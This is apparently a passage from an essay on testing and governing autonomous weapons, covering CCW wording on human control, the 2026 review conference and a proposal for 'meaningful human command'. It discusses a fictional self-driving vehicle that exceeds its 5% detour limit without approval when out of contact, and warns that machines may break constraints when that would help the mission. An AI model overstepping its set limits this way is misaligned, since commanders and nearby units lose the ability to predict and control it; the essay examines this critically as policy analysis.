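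An update replaces the software that the earlier trials tested. Few armies could repeat 300 live trials every month, but they could run the old and new versions on the same recorded camera footage, find where the two behave differently, and save the live trials for those cases. They should also test the soldiers again. An update that helps a robot spot people crouching behind bushes might also make it pause at every bush, and the squad wouldn't know to expect that from reading "improved detection" in the release notes.

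The soldiers in the trials also need to resemble those who will use the robot. If the manufacturer's engineers can foresee 27 failures out of 30, a platoon that has had the robot for a week may foresee ten. Training can narrow that gap, especially if instructors make the robot fail on purpose, but the unit has to repeat the training as people leave. A certificate could reasonably cover a robot together with a minimum amount of training, and lapse when the unit falls below that minimum.

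### The talks in Geneva

Countries have spent more than a decade discussing common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control". The expert group that drafted the text used other words, and changed them as it went along:

| Draft or report | Phrase |
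|---|---|
| July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| September 2026 | "control and human judgment" |

Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated the first phrase as another name for meaningful human control. The peace research institute SIPRI reports that the wording was one of two themes that received particular attention in 2025. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a background paper on it, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The 2025 phrase looks like a compromise that takes "control" from the campaigners and "judgement" from the American directive. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of human involvement to differ between, say, a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town.

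The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, covered much of the idea of predictability without using the word "predictable". It would have banned using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This is predictability in the broad sense, which concerns outcomes. The people responsible were to secure it partly by restricting the types of target, where and for how long the weapon could operate, and how many attacks it could make by itself. The draft also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including by learning during use, without a person's involvement. It called for realistic simulations, understandable controls, training, and a new review after any change that significantly affected how the weapon chose targets.

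Later drafts were more explicit. The last phrase in the table comes from the September 2026 report, which the chair summarised at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the group adopted the report, one delegation praised a draft's provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, according to another United Nations transcript. In a United Nations transcript from the same talks, a delegate asked for tests in conditions that reflected the unpredictability of real combat.

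Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports that in the final 15 hours, American and Russian diplomats cut the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable and reliable" way. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that they removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Both reports rely on the Washington Post, which cited three unnamed people and documents it had seen. Austria publicly told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought sweeping changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. As 谭 points out, the American directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones.

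The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" also matters, because the new word order could be read to mean that a machine exercises the control. Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

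AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the text. What remains in it is still of some use to a tester. The chair said that the measures for reducing risk depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so an army couldn't exempt a weapon by promising never to switch on its autonomous mode.

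### What the review conference decided

The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, supporters were asking only that members "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and by about 3:30 they were gone from the text.

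The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Løvold, who criticises the outcome, says both powers got what they wanted. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. At the preparatory meeting, Russia had accepted that people should control these weapons, but said that existing law is enough, that each state should choose its own form of control, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war.

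No treaty currently specifies how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. The law of war still applies, and a commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit can't judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. But when a supplier says its weapon is predictable enough, she has no agreed international test for checking that claim and must rely on her own country's rules.

### Human control or human command?

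The ICRC still called for "meaningful human control" in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference. Hepworth and colleagues want armies to replace that idea with "meaningful human command". This would extend mission command to robots, with a commander setting the purpose, the limits and an acceptable level of risk.

Their case against control is mostly practical. They take control to mean that a person directly oversees the machine and can intervene. This requires a communications link that an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to human speed, which removes much of the reason for having it. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, and that a commander doesn't direct her lieutenants' every move.

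That is a good argument against constant supervision, which few people are asking for. The 2025 draft counted limits on time, area and targets as ways of exercising judgement and control, and a commander can set all of those before losing radio contact. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that control need not mean remote steering. The two sides differ more over what should happen when a limit conflicts with the purpose.

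A story Hepworth and colleagues use to illustrate command shows this well. A soldier needs surgery, no helicopter can come, and the commander sends him to hospital in a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one, which is partly hidden by trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If it has to take a detour that adds more than 5% to the journey, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

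When the vehicle raises more dust than expected, it slows down, adding 2–3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks its path. The detour adds 7%, and the vehicle takes it even though its message to the commander doesn't get through. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the vehicle showing initiative to serve the commander's intent, as a good subordinate would.

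The vehicle might equally be one that ignores its limits when it is out of contact. The order required it to notify the commander but didn't specify whether to wait for an answer, so the vehicle decided that itself. The choice was sensible and the soldier lived. If the detour had crossed ground where another unit had orders to fire on anything that moved, the same choice would have killed him. A better order would have been: "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%, but stay west of the river." The vehicle could still choose its own route, and everyone else would know where it might be.

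Hepworth and colleagues accept that people may not be able to predict a machine's actions in every circumstance, and propose shaping its choices with constraints and preferences instead. They also say the machine must operate predictably in its situation. These claims can both be true if the machine can vary its route but always stays within its constraints. Testers would then have to show that the constraints hold when the radio is down and the mission is about to fail, because that is when breaking them would most help the machine complete the mission.

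### Can a machine fill a subordinate's role?

Western armies broadly agree on what command by intent requires. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker judged which of these principles a machine could meet, and Hepworth and colleagues have revised his verdicts:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
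| Following the commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Carrying out mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Showing disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |

The revisions rest largely on the fictional story of the wounded soldier, which assumes that the vehicle understands its orders. Machines have become much better at interpreting loosely worded instructions since 2020, so some of the new verdicts may well be right, but the story is not evidence for them. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, and that nobody has defined what such understanding would be for the machine.

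"Accepting risk" also seems to give the machine too much credit. A machine can calculate that one route carries a 10% chance of an ambush and another 4%. Deciding that the 10% route is worth the risk for the sake of a wounded man is a choice about other people's lives, and the machine has nothing to lose by it. In the story the commander makes that choice, which seems right.

Mutual trust is the one principle that everyone agrees a machine fails, because it can't trust its commander. Hepworth and colleagues think that one-way confidence may be enough. It is probably enough for a supply run, but it may not be when an order is a mistake. A lieutenant who trusts her colonel, and knows that he trusts her, can tell him that the plan will get people killed. A machine would need explicit rules for when to object, and a commander who took its objections seriously.

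An army could test a vehicle's initiative by giving it the same order in 60 situations it had never met, with blocked roads, lost radio contact and changes of front line, and asking experienced officers whether each decision stayed within the commander's intent. If all 60 decisions were acceptable, that would support a failure rate below about 5% in similar situations. The commander should also write down beforehand what she expects the vehicle to do. Lieutenants do not have to pass such a test, but the vehicle should, because a flaw in one vehicle may be present in every copy.

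A vehicle that passed its tests could still mislead the people around it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it favour a familiar beacon, which the sergeant is carrying. The soldiers decide the vehicle is fond of the sergeant. They would predict its movements correctly until somebody else picked up the beacon.

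### Who answers for its errors?

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a machine can't be held responsible. Under the 2025 draft, responsibility cannot pass to machines, and states must ensure that individuals are accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability means little without meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always precedes a weapon's use, so somebody is always responsible. They would place accountability at the level of the whole unit.

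There may still be nobody in a chain of decisions who could have prevented the error. Blaming the whole unit could leave each person even less responsible. It seems better to keep the chain and make a named person responsible for each decision. Suppose the vehicle's detour had killed the wounded soldier. The commander should answer for the death if she sent the vehicle into conditions it was not approved for, or gave it an order she knew was unclear. The official who approved it should answer if nobody had tested what it does when it reaches a limit and can't call for permission. The manufacturer should answer if it knew of the problem and didn't disclose it. If the vehicle did what everyone had good reason to expect and hit a mine that no one could have known about, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, just as if a human had been driving.

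Blame is difficult to assign when a robotic vehicle does something nobody could have foreseen. It would be unfair to punish the commander, but somebody decided that the vehicle was predictable enough to carry wounded soldiers, based on a certain number of trials in certain conditions. That person should have to sign a record of what the trials covered and left out, and the commander should get a copy before she gives the order to use the vehicle.
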